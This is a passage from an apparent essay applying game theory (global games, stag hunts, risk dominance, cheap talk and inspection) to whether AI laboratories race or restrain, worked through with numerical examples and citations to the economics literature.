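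Neither laboratory knows k exactly. Before they estimate it, every value of k is equally likely, and each laboratory's own estimate is slightly too high or too low. A laboratory that thinks the other will restrain with probability p expects to gain k − 3(1 − p) by restraining instead of racing.

A laboratory whose estimate of k is below 0 races. If its estimate is just above 0, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be below 0 as above it, so the chance that the rival races is at least about one half. At even odds, restraint is better only if k is above 1.5, so this laboratory races too. The same reasoning then applies to laboratories with slightly higher estimates, and so on upward. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first three rounds of the argument rule out restraint for estimates up to 0.21, 0.37 and 0.51. By the ninth round, the cutoff is above 1, the value in the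 running example. It approaches 1.5 but never passes it. The same argument, working down from 3, rules out racing for every estimate above 1.5.

A laboratory with an estimate of exactly 1.5 thinks its rival is equally likely to race or restrain. Risk dominance picks the action that does best at those odds, which is why the two coincide. With the running example's payoffs, both laboratories therefore race the first time they play, even if their errors are tiny and both are sure that mutual restraint would be better.

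Few people would think through nine rounds, but Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that a much cruder procedure gives the same answer. A player estimates the payoffs, treats every possible share of cooperating opponents as equally likely, and picks the action with the highest average payoff. They also mention that van Damme has linked the argument to Thomas Schelling's 1960 analysis of surprise attacks, in which a small doubt about the other side is enough to make it seem prudent to attack first.

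### Several laboratories

If each player's payoff is an average over its rivals, Morris and Shin's switching point does not depend on the number of players. With the payoffs of the running example, each of five laboratories would still restrain only if its estimate were above 1.5.

The number matters a great deal when one racer spoils restraint for everyone. Suppose N laboratories each have a private estimate of the danger, and one of them is exactly at the switching point. It will find restraint worthwhile only if all its rivals have higher estimates than its own. Since its estimate is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest and so on up to the highest of the N, the chance of this is 1/N. Restraint gains a − c if all the others restrain and loses d − b if any of them races, so it pays if

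(1/N)(a − c) > ((N − 1)/N)(d − b),

or a − c > (N − 1)(d − b).

The logit rule's long-run condition is the same, but here the condition applies to a single play. The running example fails this condition for any number of laboratories. Five laboratories would restrain themselves only if mutual restraint were worth more than 11 to each, instead of 4, and six only if it were worth more than 13. According to *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026), Carlsson and van Damme extended their two-player result to stag hunts with any finite number of players.

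A larger group can make coordination easier, as an example from De Sinopoli and colleagues' model shows. People decide whether to join an online platform that is worth joining only if enough others do. Each has a slightly imprecise estimate of the number of potential members, and everyone joins if the expected number is large enough. Likewise, a safety pact that worked with any three members would be easier to start among ten laboratories than among four, but a pact that a single outsider can ruin becomes harder to start with every laboratory added.

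### What the argument assumes

Global games yield a single equilibrium only if private information outweighs public information. If everyone reads the same precise report about the danger, each laboratory knows roughly what the others think, and there are several equilibria again. Morris and Shin give the exact condition for normally distributed errors. In the running example, when a public report estimates k with a standard deviation of 0.5, there is a single equilibrium only if the laboratories' private errors have a standard deviation below about 0.28.

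Even when there is only one equilibrium, a public report can change what laboratories do by more than its content would justify. Suppose the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the report's best estimate of k is 2, a laboratory restrains whenever its overall estimate, which combines the report with its own evidence, is above 0.64. If the report's best estimate is 1, that threshold rises to 2.36. Each laboratory learns from the report about the danger and also about what its rivals have read. A laboratory with an overall estimate of 1 would therefore restrain after an alarming report, but would race if it had reached the same estimate from private evidence alone.

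AI developers have private information from testing unreleased systems, and public information from one another's published safety reports and from accidents they all hear about. It is hard to say which kind dominates. The theory also assumes that the laboratories agree on how large one another's errors are likely to be. People who disagree about AI risk often interpret the same evidence differently, which is different from having received slightly different measurements of it.

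The conclusion that laboratories race when k is 1 also depends on there being some possible payoffs at which racing is best whatever the rival does, because the chain of reasoning starts from them. If everyone knew that k was at least 0.5, the chain could not start, and mutual restraint would remain an equilibrium. The prediction of racing does not require the opposite extreme, where restraint is best even against a racer. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) fits this, since it extends the method to a wide class of games and needs only one such extreme. In the AI case, the extreme that favours racing is easy to believe in, because many people already regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma. That view matters even to a laboratory that does not share it, if the laboratory worries that its rival might, or that its rival has the same worry about it.

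If laboratories can choose among several degrees of restraint, predicting the outcome may also require knowing how the errors are distributed. *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) proves that a unique outcome survives with any number of players and actions if each player has more reason to choose a higher action when the others do. But the surviving outcome may depend on fine details of the error distribution.

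The argument gives a better reason to expect racing in a one-time race than the long-run theorems do, because it covers a single choice by two players who think carefully. But it assumes that the players cannot communicate or wait to see what the other does. Morris and Shin treat the result as a benchmark and note that repeated play and institutions often allow players to do better.

### Players who look ahead

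*An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama, 1995) models players who plan for the future. Each member of a very large population must keep an action until a random chance to revise it, then chooses the action with the highest payoff until the next chance.

Suppose everyone restrains, with the payoffs of the running example, but people come to expect that everyone who revises will switch to racing. A player revising today will meet mostly restrainers at first and mostly racers later. If players care almost as much about the future as about the present, the share of restrainers averages about one half over the time until the player can revise again. That is below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so the player races, and the expectation comes true. More exactly, this happens whenever players' discount rate is lower than the rate at which they get to revise. An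 expected switch from racing to restraint can never be self-fulfilling, because the average share of restrainers during that switch is never above one half.

In Matsui and Matsuyama's model, restraint can unravel without any mistakes, but it continues if everyone expects it to. Krzysztof Burdzy, David Frankel and Ady Pauzner (2001) removed this dependence on expectations in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*. In their model, payoffs change at random, and at times one action is best whatever the others do. If players can revise often enough, each switches at the first chance to whichever action is risk dominant at the current payoffs, regardless of what the rest of the population is doing. Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, objects that this result depends heavily on the payoffs following a random walk, in which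 each change is independent of earlier ones.

With only a few players, one player's move can lead the others to follow, so looking ahead can favour the better equilibrium. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Riccardo Calcagno, Yuichiro Kamada, Stefano Lovo and Takuo Sugaya, 2014) shows this for two players who prepare their actions before a known deadline and can see each other's preparations. Each gets chances to revise at random moments, and only the actions in place at the deadline count.

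Suppose two laboratories with the payoffs of the running example are both preparing to race, and each gets one chance to revise per quarter on average. If one switches to restraint near the deadline, its payoff depends on what happens next. If the rival gets the next chance, it follows, and the first laboratory's payoff is 4. If the first laboratory gets the next chance, it switches back and its payoff is 2. If the deadline comes first, its payoff is 0. With t quarters left, switching is therefore worth 3(1 − e^(−2t)), which is more than the 2 from continuing to race if t is above 0.55. So a laboratory that gets a chance more than about seven weeks before the deadline switches to restraint, expecting that the other will probably follow. If both are racing six quarters before the deadline, they end in mutual restraint 99 per cent of the time, although racing is risk dominant.

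Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui (1997) reach a similar conclusion in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* for players who take turns and receive a payoff in every period. If the players are patient enough, they get the best outcome for everyone. But the theorem requires that all players receive the same payoff as one another in every outcome. The running example violates this condition because a lone racer gets 3 and a lone restrainer gets 0.

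That difference makes permanent racing an equilibrium again for patient laboratories, even when they take turns. Suppose two laboratories both plan to race whatever happens, but one restrains anyway. The other could join it and earn 4 now, but it would still be stuck with restraint when the first returns to racing, and would then earn 0. By racing, it earns 3 now and 2 next period. It prefers to race if it values a payoff next period more than half as much as the same payoff today.

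| Result | Conditions | Outcome | Fit with an AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsui and Matsuyama | Very large population; random chances to revise; little discounting | Racing can displace restraint, but not the reverse | Plans are hard to change quickly, but there are few players |
| Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner | Very large population; payoffs follow a random walk; frequent chances to revise | The currently risk-dominant action | Payoffs do change, but partly because of the players' own moves |
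| Lagunoff and Matsui | Any finite number of players; staggered moves; patience; identical payoffs | The best outcome for everyone | The number fits, but the payoffs do not |
| Calcagno and colleagues | Two players; visible preparations; payoffs only at a known deadline | The best outcome for both | Both prefer mutual restraint, but the deadline is unknown and earlier racing counts |

No row fits an AI race well. The last row is probably the closest to a race between two laboratories or two states, but its players can prepare to race for years and then undo everything just before the deadline. In a real race, those years would have produced more capable systems.

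Fudenberg and Koh model AI firms more directly, and in their model too, foresight alone does not determine whether firms race or pace. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or firms are more patient. But even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities possibly can, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk.

### When leaving is final

In repeated games, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep players cooperating. Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, examines how well this threat works when any player's exit ends cooperation permanently. In each period, two partners decide whether to stay or exit. The return from staying varies between periods, and each partner observes it with a small private error.

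Without these errors, the most cooperative equilibrium does not depend on how much a partner loses by staying when the other exits, because in equilibrium that never happens. With them, this loss matters even though the partners almost never miscoordinate. They stay only if staying is risk dominant in a one-period game whose payoff for mutual staying includes the value of the future partnership. In one of Chassang's numerical examples, the partnership could be worth anything from 5.3 to 9.9 without errors, but with them the only possible value is 7.4. If returns vary less, there are two stable equilibria with errors, worth 5.2 and 9.5. As the loss from being abandoned grows without limit, immediate exit becomes the only outcome.

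Chassang also considers partnerships with almost constant returns. Lasting cooperation is then possible only if staying is risk dominant when the partners value staying at what they would earn by cooperating forever.

This criterion gives a more hopeful answer for the running example than a single play does. Suppose two laboratories receive its payoffs every quarter, and the first to race ends restraint for good. The racer earns 3 per quarter and the other earns 0 for m quarters, until the laggard catches up. From then on both earn 2. If each laboratory values a payoff next quarter at δ times the same payoff now, mutual restraint meets Chassang's criterion exactly when

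δ^m > 1/3.

If δ is 0.95, restraint can last if the laggard would catch up within 21 quarters, or about five years. If δ is 0.8, perhaps because the whole game has a substantial chance of ending each quarter, the laggard would have to catch up within four quarters. If it could never catch up, no amount of patience would be enough. Chassang's theorem covers only two players, but if it extends to the game in which one racer spoils restraint for all, five laboratories with a δ of 0.95 would also need a laggard to recover within four quarters.

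So whether fear destroys restraint depends largely on how long a betrayed laboratory stays behind. A policy that helped laggards catch up, such as guaranteed access to computing power after a rival breaks an agreement, could protect restraint even if it were never used, because it would reduce both the loss from being betrayed and the gain from betraying.

A good reputation may not help much when a game can end for good. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance of such an ending. That possibility can make reputation worthless even to a patient player whose every action is visible, although under some conditions reputation keeps its full value.

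### Promises and inspection

Laboratories can also talk before they choose. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking should make no difference in some stag hunts. In his example, two players earn 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player earns 8 and the other earns 0. A player who intends to play safe still prefers the other to cooperate, since 8 is more than 7, and so has reason to promise cooperation. An agreement to cooperate therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do."

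The running example has the same structure, and an AI race would almost certainly have it too. When a rival holds back, a racing laboratory gets more of the market and faces less shared danger, so it benefits in both ways from being believed.

Morris and Shin find the same obstacle when players talk about their private estimates rather than their intentions. If a player who does not plan to cooperate would still gain from the other's cooperation, the players cannot reach the efficient outcome just by reporting what they know. Partly informative talk may still help. A laboratory's warning about the danger of racing is suspect for the same reason as its promise of restraint, since a laboratory that plans to race would still want its rivals to fear racing.

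The usual reply accepts Aumann's logic but doubts that people behave that way. If a laboratory promises restraint and expects its rival to believe the promise, it does better by keeping it, earning 4 rather than 3. Talk may also make mutual restraint the obvious outcome to expect. Charness (1998) tested Aumann's conjecture in an experiment where one player could send the other a message. Messages were very effective when the sender wrote them before choosing an action, but made little difference when the sender had already chosen in secret. AI companies usually announce policies after their leaders have decided what to do, so their promises may resemble the less effective kind.

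Inspection helps because it produces evidence that a racer cannot easily fake. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an even chance that its rival's promise is true. An inspection always clears an honest laboratory and catches a racing one with probability q. After a clean result, the chance that the promise is true is 1/(2 − q), which exceeds the 2/3 needed for restraint if q is above one half. Even a fairly unreliable inspection can therefore be enough between two laboratories. If five laboratories inspect one another and a single racer would spoil restraint, each needs a 2/3 chance that all four rivals are honest, so q must be at least 0.89.

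Inspection results should also be public. If each laboratory privately receives a slightly different account, it may be less willing to hold back because it is unsure what the others have concluded. A report that all of them read at the same time removes much of that doubt.

Verification can also let one laboratory stop first. If it can prove that it has stopped and cannot secretly restart, its rival's best reply in the running example is to stop too. Where one racer spoils restraint for everyone, the laboratories could stop one after another, each after checking those before it. But the first to stop loses out while it waits for the others. If five laboratories stop one quarter apart, the first gets 0 instead of 2 for four quarters and then needs four quarters of mutual restraint to recover the loss, so it breaks even only after two years.
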